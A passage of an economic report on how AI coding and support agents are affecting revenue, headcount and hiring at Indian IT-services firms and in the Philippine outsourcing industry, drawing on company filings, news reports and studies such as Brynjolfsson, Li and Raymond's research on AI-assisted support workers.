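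TCS has since returned to growth. Its revenue in the September 2026 quarter was $7.64 billion, up 2.4% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as ‘Anti-AI’ Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026). Business Standard's *TCS Q2 results* (2026) gives a rise of 11.2% for the same quarter because it measures revenue in rupees, and a dollar bought about 9% more rupees than a year earlier. Growth in dollars, or at constant exchange rates, is a better guide to demand.

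In April–June 2026, revenue grew by 1–3% at four large firms, TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech, according to Reuters. It grew faster at two mid-sized firms, by 16% at Persistent and about a third at Coforge. The four large firms did no better in the following quarter. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports growth of 2.8% at TCS, 2.6% at HCLTech, 1.5% at Infosys and 0.6% at Wipro. Tech Mahindra, also a large firm, grew by 7.2%.

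Infosys is weaker than its headline growth suggests. In July it forecast growth of 1.5–3% for FY27, including about 1.7 percentage points from recent acquisitions. In October it cut the forecast to 1–2%, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). If the acquisitions still add 1.7 points, growth in the rest of the business will be between −0.7% and 0.3%.

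AI is only one reason for this. Infosys also blamed a cancelled project, lower spending by a European manufacturer, and clients' caution about the economy. It is also moving more work to India, where it charges less for staff than it does in the client's country.

TCS says that when it offers clients savings, many give it more work, so its revenue doesn't fall much. That would mean a price elasticity of demand close to 1, but only if the work is new. Some of it may come from other suppliers, since many clients are cutting costs by using fewer firms. Such consolidation deals made up 20% of the value of the large contracts Infosys won in the June quarter.

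Profit margins have held up better than one would expect under hourly billing. Dhruvaraj found that the large firms mostly kept or improved their operating margins in the September quarter, which HCLTech partly credited to its own use of AI. The weak rupee also helps because the firms earn largely in foreign currencies and pay most of their staff in rupees. In the June quarter it added 0.7 points to Infosys's margin, which rose by only 0.2 points overall.

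### Why are mid-sized firms growing faster?

IT firms used to win contracts by having a large workforce. If a bank needed 2,000 programmers, only a few suppliers could provide them. If agents allow 800 people to do the same work, more firms can bid. Kalra told Reuters that AI was helping Persistent win larger deals than it could have won before.

Mid-sized firms also have less existing revenue to protect. Suppose a large firm earns $10 million a year from a contract, and agents make it possible to do the work for $7 million. If the large firm lowers its price to $7 million, it loses $3 million of annual revenue, while a challenger that wins the contract at that price gains $7 million. The large firm therefore has a reason to wait until a competitor or the client forces it to cut its price.

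Some financial companies report that AI has raised their productivity in software development by 20–40%, according to Webindia123's *Agentic AI adoption by global banks could put further pressure* (2026). In the same article, the brokerage Kotak Institutional Equities expects this to reduce what established suppliers earn from existing banking work, while new spending on AI creates openings for mid-sized firms. Phil Fersht of the research company HFS told Reuters that smaller firms win pilot projects by sending in senior people quickly and being flexible on price.

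Such a firm can grow without a matching increase in labour. Kashish reports that Coforge's revenue rose by roughly 30% in FY26, while its staff costs rose by only about 20%.

Size still helps in deals like the E.ON contract, which suits a supplier that can afford to go unpaid for a year. Fast growth at mid-sized firms is weak evidence that clients are buying more in total, because much of it may be business taken from larger rivals. Acquisitions may also have added to that growth, as they did at Infosys.

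### What counts as AI revenue?

Indian firms point to rapidly growing AI revenue as proof that new work can replace what they lose. TCS puts its AI revenue at $3.1 billion a year, and Infosys reports that AI made up 10.5% of its revenue in the September quarter.

TCS's figure is annualised, meaning one quarter's revenue multiplied by four. The quarter itself brought in about $775 million, or 10.1% of TCS's total revenue for the quarter, compared with about $540 million, or 10.5%, at Infosys.

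A bigger problem is that firms may define AI revenue differently. When TCS first published an AI figure in December 2025, it did not explain what it had counted, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *TCS Says AI Now Contributes $1.5 Billion in Annual Revenue*. The total might include AI components inside larger contracts, or only separate AI projects. Infosys counts work in six areas, including preparing data for AI and modernising old systems. If a bank pays $10 million to modernise its software and $1 million of that is for AI features, one firm might report $10 million of AI revenue and another $1 million.

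Other firms use narrower measures. HCLTech reports $219 million a quarter from what it calls advanced AI. Bardia points out in *TCS lifts curtain to peg yearly revenue from AI at $1.5 bn* that Accenture excludes data work, older kinds of AI and AI used in delivering its services from its own advanced AI figure. Because the measures differ, ranking these companies by AI revenue would be meaningless.

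Comparing one firm's AI revenue over time is more useful than comparing different firms, provided the firm hasn't changed its definition of AI revenue. In the September 2025 quarter, TCS had annualised AI revenue of $1.5 billion and total quarterly revenue of $7.466 billion, according to FinTech BizNews' *TCS* (2025).

| TCS revenue, July–September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $375m | $775m |
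| Everything else | $7,091m | $6,867m |
| Total | $7,466m | $7,642m |

TCS's AI revenue more than doubled, but its other revenue shrank by about 3%. Price cuts and automation may have reduced its revenue from older work while it won new AI projects. TCS may also have added AI to existing contracts and started counting them as AI revenue, which would overstate both the gain and the loss. Infosys shows the same pattern over a single quarter, when its AI revenue grew by about $120 million but its total revenue grew by only about $60 million.

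AI revenue is also less secure than the revenue it replaces. Krithivasan told analysts that many AI projects last only one or two quarters, after which TCS has to win new ones, whereas a maintenance contract brings in money every year. An annual estimate made by multiplying one quarter's AI revenue by four therefore assumes that TCS will keep replacing the projects that end. But AI work seems profitable. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *TCS Q2 profit rises 8% YoY, AI revenue crosses $3 billion* that TCS earns a higher margin on it than on its average work.

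### Could IT services disappear by 2030?

In February 2026, Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario rather than a forecast, in which AI agents wreck India's IT exports. *TCS, Infosys, Wipro at risk as AI threatens India’s IT export engine* (Padmanabhan, 2026) summarises the part on India. In the scenario, coding agents become almost as cheap as the electricity they use, and clients cancel contracts with TCS, Infosys and Wipro. India loses export income that helps pay for its imports, and the rupee falls by 18% in four months. By early 2028, the International Monetary Fund is holding preliminary talks with the Indian government.

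The scenario's central argument about wages is sound. An Indian programmer at $25 an hour is a bargain next to an American at $100, but not next to an agent that does the same work for $2. Clients can also benefit from agents without replacing a supplier. In the scenario, a procurement manager gets a 30% discount by threatening to build a replacement with AI. Six months later, Persistent's clients were asking for almost the same discount.

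The assumption about cost is much weaker. The software company that He and colleagues studied paid far more than the cost of electricity for its AI tools and still needed people to review the code. Agents would have to become far cheaper and more reliable for the scenario to come true on schedule.

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in OpenAI, predicts that IT services will vanish by 2030. The best argument for such an early date is that agents are improving quickly on tests such as the Remote Labor Index. A collapse would be hard to predict from current revenue, because clients are still paying under contracts they signed before agents were this capable.

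But to lose 90% of its revenue in four years, the industry would have to shrink by about 44% a year. HCLTech's Vijayakumar expects AI to disrupt about 40% of the industry, and that part to shrink by 3–5% a year. At that upper rate, the industry would lose about 7% of its total revenue over four years, before counting any new AI work. HCLTech has an interest in reassuring investors, but its estimate is much closer to what the large firms have experienced so far.

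Optimists argue that companies need outsiders to install and maintain AI. An agent that handles insurance claims, for example, has to work with decades-old databases, follow rules about who may see medical records and pass difficult cases to a person. Someone also has to retest it whenever the model changes. The brokerage Systematix makes this case in Webindia123's *AI adoption to sustain demand for Indian IT services firms* (2026), citing Ode with Anthropic, a services company that helps mid-sized businesses install Anthropic's models. Anthropic would have little reason to back Ode if clients could easily do this work alone.

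Large clients are already buying this kind of help. In the June quarter, TCS signed an $800 million deal to rebuild the systems of SKF, a Swedish bearing maker, around AI and then run them (TCS, 2026). Infosys (2026) cites market estimates that AI will create $300–400 billion of additional services work by 2030, about as much as the Indian industry's revenue today. But Infosys sells these services, and Indian firms would share that market with competitors elsewhere.

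Even if clients still need outside suppliers, they may spend less on them. Suppose a client replaces a $10 million-a-year maintenance contract by paying the same supplier $5 million once to install agents and $5 million a year to look after them. The supplier's revenue from this client is unchanged in the first year and halves in the second. To avoid a decline, the supplier has to sell another $5 million of installation work every year.

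The outsiders also don't have to be Indian. Ode competes for mid-sized clients, and much of the new work involves engineers spending time with the client's staff, which reduces the advantage of being in a low-wage country. Systematix itself expects continued pressure on firms that charge for labour. There is therefore a stronger case that demand will continue than that revenue will.

### What does the fall in share prices mean?

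Investors took the pessimistic forecasts seriously. The Nifty IT index, which tracks ten Indian IT companies, had fallen 24% for the year by 8 June, according to Business Today's *TCS, HCL Tech, Infosys, Wipro among top IT losers* (2026). By August, the ten companies had lost $73 billion in market value. These figures measure share prices, not what the companies charged clients.

Share prices depend on profits many years ahead, so a small change in expectations can move them a lot. A simple formula values a company at next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate they expect. If investors require 11% and expect profits to grow by 5% a year forever, they will pay 16.7 times next year's profit. If they expect 3.5% growth instead, they will pay 13.3 times, a fifth less, even if the company has lost no contracts.

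Expectations can also recover while business gets worse. The Nifty IT index rose by 17.7% in October, the same month Infosys cut its revenue forecast. Business Standard's *Nifty IT rebounds 21% in over 4 months* (2026) attributes much of the recovery since June to fading fears that AI would wipe out the industry. On 16 November, the index was still down 15.7% for the year. India's index of consumer-goods companies was down 14%, although coding agents pose no obvious threat to their business.

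## Are India's IT jobs disappearing, and is AI the cause?

India's IT industry is still adding jobs. Its five largest firms had about 1.55 million staff in September 2026, 16,055 more than in March, but four of them employ fewer people than they did in 2022 or 2023. AI is already reducing the need for experienced staff who maintain, test and support software. But the declines at Infosys and Wipro mostly came before coding agents were widely used, and AI is only one of several reasons the large firms have grown so little since.

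### What do the companies' own figures show?

Indian IT firms publish their headcount every quarter. The table starts with TCS's reported headcount for September 2022, near the height of the pandemic boom. The latest figures come from Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026), EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026) and IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). Most of the figures for March and June come from Entrepreneur India's *From TCS to TechM, Headcount Declines Echo Vembu’s IT Hiring Concerns* (2026), and Wipro's for September 2025 comes from People Matters' *Wipro workforce grows in Q2 as freshers join despite sector slowdown* (2025). Wipro's latest headcount is the total implied by Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27,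 but demand remains weak* (2026) minus the headcounts of the other four firms.

| Firm | 2022 or 2023 | September 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 616,171 (September 2022) | 593,314 | 584,519 | 593,798 | 598,056 |
| Infosys | about 348,000 (2023) | 331,991 | 328,594 | 328,062 | 332,542 |
| HCLTech | – | 226,640 | 227,181 | 223,889 | 230,339 |
| Wipro | about 256,000 (2023) | 235,492 | 242,156 | 243,044 | about 236,500 |
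| Tech Mahindra | – | – | 147,623 | 146,760 | 148,688 |
| Total | – | – | 1,530,073 | 1,535,553 | 1,546,128 |

(The firms count staff worldwide, most of whom work in India. The 2023 figures are estimates based on percentage changes published by the credit-rating agency S&P.)

The five firms added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, but the whole improvement came from TCS, which lost 14,665 people in the 2025 period and gained 13,537 in 2026. Net additions at the other four firms fell from 17,762 to 2,518, partly because Wipro shrank by about 6,500 people in the September 2026 quarter.

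In July 2025, TCS announced that it would cut 2% of its 613,000 jobs, mostly among middle and senior managers. Its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason, according to Reuters' *India's new IT playbook begins with layoffs* (2025). Headcount then fell by 19,755 in one quarter. People Matters reports that TCS told reporters it had released only about 6,000 people, but a union accused the company of forcing others to resign (Outlook Business' *TCS Cut Nearly 20,000 Jobs in Q2, Union Alleges Forced Resignations* (2025)).

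TCS's number could be right. At its usual rate of turnover, about 20,000 people leave in an ordinary quarter, so 6,000 layoffs and very little hiring would produce the same fall. But these figures don't distinguish forced resignations from ordinary ones, so they can't settle the dispute.

*Jobs Swallowed by AI* (Bang, 2026) reports S&P's finding that Infosys and Wipro had 5–6% fewer staff in March 2026 than in 2023, with a similar trend at TCS and Tech Mahindra. The Financial Times drew on these numbers in August 2026 when it reported that several large employers had cut staff by as much as 6%. Semafor's *India’s IT sector downsizes amid AI disruption* (2026) describes the cut as made "this year", which doesn't match the companies' figures.

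Most of the decline in staff at Infosys and Wipro had happened by March 2025. Wipro was already down to 244,707 people in September 2023, according to Outlook Business' *Wipro Q2 Net Profit Almost Flat At Rs 2,667 Crore*. It had 1% fewer in March 2026, although acquisitions had added some staff in between. Infosys had about 323,600 people in March 2025 and has grown by almost 3% since.

Nasscom estimates that the whole industry's headcount grew by 2.3% in FY26, or about 134,000 jobs. The five largest firms lost at least 1,900 people in the same year. They added 3,097 in the first half, but in the second half four of them lost a combined 4,987 and Tech Mahindra had no net additions. Their combined headcount is about a quarter of the industry's, so they can shrink while the industry grows. After the TCS announcement, experts predicted that the industry could lose around half a million jobs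 within two to three years (Reuters' *India tech giant TCS layoffs herald AI shakeup* (2025)). Nasscom's FY26 estimate does not show such a loss, but the forecast runs until 2028.

### Who is getting hired?

The large firms are hiring many freshers. From April to September, Infosys took on 8,000, HCLTech 7,192 and TCS at least 10,000, while Wipro had hired only 1,000. Together that makes about 26,000, far more than the 16,055 net additions, so departures exceeded the hiring of experienced staff by about 10,000. Some such gap is normal in a pyramid, where freshers eventually replace the people who leave from higher up. (The research company UnearthInsight puts the five firms' fresher intake at only 12,000–13,000, which is hard to square with the companies' own numbers.)

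Agents do best at the routine work that freshers used to do, but they could still make hiring freshers more attractive by letting them do the work of more expensive engineers. In the hypothetical ten-person team in the first section, the client pays $40,000 a year for either a fresher who costs the firm $15,000 or an engineer who costs $30,000. If an agent enables the fresher to handle tickets that used to need the engineer, the firm's margin on that job rises from $10,000 to $25,000, before the cost of the agent. But a firm that just wanted to cut costs would also replace engineers with freshers, so a larger intake of freshers isn't clear evidence for or against an effect of AI.

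Demand is falling for some mid-level IT workers. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies are laying off more people than they are replacing, particularly those with five to twelve years' experience. The affected jobs are in application maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support and first- and second-line support, where AI reduces the need for routine work. IT hiring overall has fallen by 3%, but hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by around 16% a year.

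Hiring for the remaining jobs must therefore have fallen by more than 3%. Sharma didn't say what share of hiring the growing fields made up. If it was a fifth a year ago, hiring for everything else fell by about 8%, and if it was two-fifths, by about 16%. These percentages describe new hires, so the total number of jobs didn't necessarily fall by as much.

Moving from a shrinking field to a growing one is hard. A tester with ten years' experience may know a bank's software well but nothing about securing a cloud system. Bang retells the story of a 45-year-old in Bengaluru who built AI tools at the American software company Oracle until it laid him off in March. He applied to hundreds of companies, and his new job pays a quarter of his old salary.

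Some analysts expect the staffing pyramid to become a diamond, with fewer juniors and more mid-level specialists, according to The Week. Job advertisements fit this prediction better than fresher hiring does. In September, IT-services firms had 57,000 openings, an 18-month high, and nearly 60% were for mid-senior or senior staff (Business Standard's *IT services hiring demand hits 18-month high in September* (2026)). A month earlier, IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) reported that overall demand for tech work was up 10% on the year, while demand for entry-level IT roles had eased. Firms recruit many freshers directly from colleges, so advertisements may not reflect that hiring. Companies also seem to be looking for experienced specialists while letting experienced maintenance staff go.

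Monthly openings are a poor guide to the trend. Openings across the tech sector had been at a 28-month low in June, though demand for AI, cloud and security skills held up (Business Today's *IT hiring falls to 28 month low* (2026)). The staffing firm Xpheno, which supplied the June and September figures, also reports a 3% fall in headcount in IT and engineering departments in 2026, according to an October article in the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi. But the large firms' filings show that their headcount grew. The filings are the better source for total employment, though they don't separate engineers from other staff.

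### Did the firms hire too many people during the boom?

In the September quarter of 2022, TCS's revenue was growing by 15.4% a year at constant exchange rates, and its attrition, the share of staff who leave in a year, was 21.5%. Companies were moving their business online, and IT firms were competing for programmers. When ChatGPT came out, analysts expected TCS's revenue to reach about $37 billion in FY26, according to columnist Mukherjee, but it came to about $30 billion.

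If overhiring explained the slowdown, headcount would have started falling in every kind of job as soon as demand cooled, then levelled off once the surplus was gone. Wipro fits this pattern well. Most of its decline came in 2023, when it told investors it would honour its backlog of job offers before recruiting on campuses again. Infosys also fits, since it shrank after 2023 and has grown since March 2025.

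Overhiring explains the layoffs at TCS less well. A firm with 7% too many people and annual attrition of 13% can shed the surplus in about six months by not replacing those who leave, so TCS should have had time to correct its overhiring of 2022 long before it started layoffs in 2025. A surplus of managers could last longer, if they resign less often than junior staff, but overhiring doesn't explain why firms now need fewer testers and more cloud engineers.

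### Are clients short of money?

When clients cut their budgets, revenue and headcount should fall together, and both fell at TCS. Its revenue in the September quarter of 2025 was 3.3% lower than a year earlier at constant exchange rates, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat*. Its headcount fell by 3.2% during the same quarter, a cut that a firm without AI might also have made.

However, clients' total spending on technology is rising. New Kerala's *Indian IT Services Growth Stays Range-Bound at 3% Amid AI Deflation Pressures* cites estimates from the research firm Gartner that total technology spending grew by 10.9% in 2025, while spending on IT services grew by only 3.1%. A brokerage quoted in the article argues that budgets aren't growing fast enough to pay for both AI infrastructure and services. If so, AI is hurting Indian firms by diverting their clients' money, even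 where it doesn't do their work. For example, a bank that spends an extra $10 million on AI computing may postpone a software project of the same size, and programmers would lose that work even though no agent had replaced them.

The Gartner totals probably exaggerate this effect, because much of the growth comes from technology companies building data centres. The totals aren't evidence that an ordinary retailer or manufacturer has more to spend. The Week reports that optional spending is flat or falling among clients in communications, retail and parts of manufacturing.

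Weak budgets therefore explain part of the slowdown, especially at TCS in 2025. They explain less well why maintenance and security staff have fared differently. A client short of money might postpone new projects but would still have to maintain its existing systems, so maintenance jobs should be among the safer ones.

### Are the jobs moving somewhere else?

TBR's *How Will Advanced AI Impact Pricing, Labor Practices and Client Expectations?* reports that offshore and nearshore headcount at 30 large IT-services vendors rose by 1.2% in the third quarter of 2025, while headcount in the clients' own countries fell by 1%. Tighter American visa rules could produce the opposite pattern by leading Indian firms to hire more people in the United States and fewer in India. The $100,000 fee for new skilled-worker visas took effect only near the end of that quarter, so later figures could look different.

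The visa rules do affect what headcounts measure. Business Standard reports that firms have hired more temporary local workers because of the rules, and that subcontracting costs have risen. TCS confirmed in October that it was using more subcontractors, though HCLTech and Infosys expected their own subcontracting costs to remain stable. If firms don't count these workers as employees, headcount understates how much labour they use. A job lost from the payroll also doesn't necessarily mean that AI now does the work.

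Multinationals may also be moving work from outsourcing firms to their own global capability centres (GCCs) in India, which would reduce jobs at the outsourcing firms but keep most of the employment in the country. If this were the main cause, the large outsourcing firms would stagnate while India's total IT employment kept growing, and people who lost jobs at Infosys would find similar ones nearby.

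Total IT employment in India grew by about 134,000 jobs in FY26, while the five largest firms shrank. Global capability centres (GCCs) have around 1.8 million staff, so they would have had to grow by about 8% to account for all the increase. Mid-sized firms such as Persistent and Coforge, which are growing much faster than the large ones, probably contributed too. The total doesn't show how many of the new GCC jobs replaced work that outsourcing firms used to do.

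The prediction that displaced staff can simply change employers is less well supported. Sharma describes a widening skills gap between the jobs that are disappearing and those that are growing. GCC jobs aren't necessarily safe from the slowdown either. The Week's *India's active tech talent demand hits 28-month low in June* (2026) reports that when tech openings fell that month, hiring was weak in every segment, including GCCs. The Oracle engineer in Bengaluru worked directly for a multinational, so his job didn't move from an outsourcing firm to an in-house office.

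GCCs therefore explain much of the difference between the large firms and the industry as a whole, but they don't explain why companies want different kinds of workers.

### What points to AI?

If agents save labour, firms should be able to earn more revenue with the same number of people. Kashish reports that HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, told analysts in 2025 that revenue had grown by 4–5% over the previous two years without growth in headcount. He also said that productivity gains had led HCLTech to release a good number of people, and that it couldn't easily redeploy all of them because automation was taking over some entry-level tasks. This is unusually direct testimony from an employer, but HCLTech sells AI services, so he has a reason to advertise what they can do.

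The figures for the year to September 2026 show a modest gap between revenue and headcount:

| Firm | Revenue | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| TCS | +2.8% | +0.8% |
| HCLTech | +2.6% | +1.6% |
| Infosys | +1.5% | +0.2% |
| Wipro | +0.6% | +0.4% |

Weighted by size, revenue grew about 1.4 percentage points faster than headcount. UnearthInsight's founder, Gaurav Vasu, told Business Standard that the relationship between the two was still largely linear. It isn't clear that AI caused the gap. At TCS, dollar revenue per employee rose about 13% between September 2022 and September 2025, while surplus staff from the boom were leaving, but only 1.5% in the following year, when agents were far more capable.

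But revenue per employee can fail to reflect most of AI's effect, because it doesn't rise when clients receive the whole saving. Revenue is weaker instead, and it is hard to tell whether AI or weak demand is the cause.

The clearest sign that AI is a cause is therefore the pattern across jobs. Demand for experienced people is falling in maintenance, manual testing and basic support, which agents can do, while it rises in related fields. None of the other explanations predicts this. However, the evidence comes mainly from staffing companies, which have no comparison group to show what would have happened without AI.

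The pattern by age is different in the United States. Using payroll data, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In India, mid-career staff in routine roles seem to be struggling, while firms recruit graduates. One possible reason is that an American graduate costs several times as much as an Indian one, so an employer saves more by giving the work to an agent. The data also differ, because the Stanford study measures how many young people have jobs, whereas the Indian firms report how many they recruit. Neither source proves that AI is the cause. The Stanford study is descriptive, and employment of young workers in exposed occupations may be lower for other reasons, such as the end of the boom in tech hiring.

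Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot, described in the second section, has a stronger design, but its estimate for technical hiring in India is too imprecise to show whether hiring rose or fell. It also leaves out the outsourcing firms and ends before agents could do most of what they do now.

### How much of the slowdown is due to AI?

HCLTech expects AI to reduce revenue from its existing business by 2–3% a year. If the other large firms lose as much, and if AI also accounts for the entire 1.4-point gap between revenue and headcount growth, a rough estimate is that AI is reducing headcount at the five largest firms by 4%, or about 60,000 jobs, a year.

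This calculation probably overstates the net effect, because it ignores the work that AI creates. TCS's quarterly AI revenue grew by $400 million in the year to September, which is about 5% of its total quarterly revenue a year earlier. Some of that was existing work under a new label, but if most of it was new, the new work could have offset the jobs lost elsewhere. But the calculation would be too low if other firms are losing more revenue to AI than HCLTech is.

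AI's share of the slowdown also depends on what counts as normal growth. TCS was growing by about 15% a year in late 2022 and now grows by about 3%. If AI cut growth by 2–3 points, it would explain at most a quarter of that drop. But the 2022 growth came during an exceptional boom. Global spending on IT services grew by an average of 5% a year over the past decade and by 3% in 2025, according to New Kerala. If 5% is normal, the shortfall is only about 2 points, and AI could explain all of it.

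AI is unlikely to be the only cause, because the slowdown began before coding agents could do much of the work. Crisil, an Indian credit-rating agency, says the slowdown has already lasted four years and expects AI, weak spending and geopolitical uncertainty to deepen it (IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals*). AI probably caused very little of the fall in headcount in 2023. It is likely to be an important reason growth hasn't recovered since 2025, and the main reason demand for experienced maintenance and testing staff is falling.

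TCS's chairman, N. Chandrasekaran, said in June that agents could take over half of the company's technical roles within three years, according to Bang. At a loss of 4% a year, half the jobs would disappear in about 17 years. Chandrasekaran predicted only that TCS would hire fewer people than it used to, not that headcount would halve. If he is right about the agents, TCS will have to find a lot of new work for its existing staff.

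## Why is Philippine outsourcing employment still growing?

The Philippine contact-centre segment added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and reached 1.68 million, although many people expected call centres to be among the first workplaces where AI replaced staff, since chat and voice agents can already answer simple questions from customers. The country has been winning a larger share of the world's outsourced work, and because its workers are paid less than Americans, employers have less to gain from replacing them. But *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (CNA, June 2026) reported that automation was starting to replace tasks that workers in both countries had handled. The industry as a whole also added far fewer jobs in 2025 than in 2024, and its trade body now considers a small decline by 2028 possible.

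### How fast is the industry growing?

The growth rates below come from the revenue and headcount figures that IBPAP, the trade body, publishes for the whole IT-BPM industry.

| Year | Revenue | Growth | Workers | Growth | Jobs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $32.5bn | 10.2% | 1.57m | 8.3% | 120,000 |
| 2023 | $35.5bn | 9.2% | 1.70m | 8.3% | 130,000 |
| 2024 | $38.0bn | 7.0% | 1.82m | 7.1% | 120,000 |
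| 2025 | $40.3bn | 6.1% | 1.89m | 3.8% | 70,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | $42.3bn | 5.0% | 1.94m | 2.6% | 50,000 |

Other sources give different rates of job growth for 2025. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) gives 4.4%, which comes from rounding the workforce up to 1.9 million, as IBPAP's president did in Manila Bulletin's *Philippine IT-BPM forecast to exceed 3% global average growth* (2026). The economist J.C. Punongbayan gives 3.7% in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), which matches the growth of the contact-centre segment alone, from 1.62 million to 1.68 million. IBPAP's own figures are also rounded, so the true rate could be between 3.3% and 4.4%. All of these rates are well below the 7.1% growth in 2024, but close to the 2016–2019 average of 4.2% a year.

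Revenue per worker rose by about 2% in 2025. Ammachchi attributes the gap between revenue and job growth to automation and outcome-based pricing. A shift towards better-paid work would have the same effect, since GCCs earn $32,300 per worker and contact centres $20,100.

IBPAP's totals may be too high. The Philippine Statistics Authority (2023) counted 849,058 IT-BPM workers in 2021, while IBPAP counted 1.45 million, though the two counts may cover different kinds of business. Their growth rates for that year are much closer, at 10.8% and 9.8%, so IBPAP's trend is more reliable than its totals.

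The contact-centre figures come from another trade association, CXAP, which expects the segment to reach 1.73 million workers in 2026 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*). IBPAP's definition of the segment also includes accounting, human resources and content moderation, so the number of people answering customers could have fallen while the segment grew.

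### Did AI force the industry to cut its target?

In 2022, IBPAP set a target of 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. In July 2026, it cut the target to 1.85–2.14 million workers and $43.3–50.5 billion (IBPAP, 2026). *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026) reports that IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, blamed the rapid adoption of AI, slower decisions by buyers and competition from countries such as South Africa, Egypt and Colombia.

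The cut could mean that AI has damaged the industry's prospects, or that the original target was too high. The table shows how fast the industry would have to grow from 2025 to reach each figure.

| Target for 2028 | Workers | Yearly growth needed | Revenue | Yearly growth needed | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5m | 9.8% | $59bn | 13.5% | $23,600 |
| Revised, upper end | 2.14m | 4.2% | $50.5bn | 7.8% | $23,600 |
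| Revised, lower end | 1.85m | −0.7% | $43.3bn | 2.4% | $23,400 |

Punongbayan sees the revision partly as a correction of ambitious expectations, because its upper end requires job growth close to the 2025 rate. The original target was ambitious, requiring headcount to grow by about 8% a year from 2022, compared with 4.7% a year over the five years to 2021. IBPAP set that target during a boom, and the roadmap assumed that growth would continue at 8.5%, according to Newsbytes.PH.

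However, headcount stayed almost exactly on course for two years, and at the end of 2024 it was only about 13,000 below a steady path to 2.5 million. A year later, the gap was about 90,000. An over-ambitious target doesn't explain why growth dropped suddenly in 2025. AI might explain it, since chat and voice agents were improving quickly, but so might cautious buyers and competition from other countries.

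Growth in the lower half of the new range would also be too slow to be a return to normal. The midpoint, about 2 million workers, implies growth of 1.8% a year, less than half the rate before the pandemic. The upper end looks unlikely on IBPAP's own forecasts. Cruz reports that IBPAP expects 1.99 million workers in 2027, so reaching 2.14 million would take 150,000 new jobs in 2028, more than the industry has added in any year since 2016.

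All three targets imply revenue of about $23,500 per worker, so IBPAP has lowered its revenue forecast without assuming that each dollar of revenue will need fewer workers. This would make more sense if clients received most of the savings from AI than if companies kept their sales while replacing staff, because revenue and working hours would then fall together. The lower end of the range also allows for problems unrelated to AI, including poor infrastructure and policies that discourage investors.

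The original target would probably have needed correcting even without AI, once the boom ended. But the end of the boom explains only a return to growth of about 4%. A fall to 1.85 million would need another cause, and the revision alone can't show whether that would mainly be AI or competition from other countries.

### What happened when support workers got an AI assistant?

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on AI in this kind of work. It covers 5,172 people who provided technical support by chat to small American businesses for a large software company. About 89% worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines, and some worked for outsourcing firms.

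The assistant used a version of OpenAI's GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT. The assistant's developer trained the model further on past support conversations, labelled by how quickly the worker had solved the problem and whether the worker was a top performer. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Customers never saw the suggestions, and workers could use, edit or ignore them.

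Workers received the assistant at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The developer had only two trainers, who ran small three-hour sessions, and the software company had bought a limited number of licences. Managers also avoided sending a whole team to training at once, because customers would have had to wait. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% by January 2021.

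Because the rollout was staggered, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could use workers who didn't yet have the assistant as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis. They also adjusted for each worker's usual performance and for improvement with experience.

Before getting the assistant, workers resolved an average of 1.97 chats an hour. The assistant raised this by 0.30, or 15%. Chats became 8.5% shorter, and workers could handle more of them at once. Neither customer satisfaction nor the share of problems solved changed significantly.

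The least skilled and least experienced workers gained the most. Those in the lowest fifth by skill resolved 36% more chats an hour, while those in the top fifth had no gain. Workers with less than a month's experience resolved about 0.7 more chats an hour, while those with over a year's improved little or not at all. New workers with the assistant performed as well after two months in the job as workers without it did after more than six.

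For the best workers, customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved fell slightly. The assistant's suggestions may have distracted them, or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. This could eventually make the assistant worse too, because its training depends on good replies from such workers.

Some of the improvement seems to have come from learning. During software outages, workers who had used the assistant still performed better than they had before the rollout. The assistant also improved workers' written English, especially among the least fluent. Customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often, and fewer new workers quit.

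Managers chose who got access first, so the estimate could be biased if they favoured workers who were about to improve anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using when the first person on each worker's team got access, which depended less on individual performance. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 chats an hour. Results were similar to the main estimate in a small randomised pilot, in which they could identify 22 workers with the assistant.

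A much larger randomised experiment at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba supports the finding about weaker workers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that an AI assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions made service faster and raised customers' ratings. Ratings improved most for the workers whose ratings had been lowest.

### Why doesn't higher productivity settle what happens to jobs?

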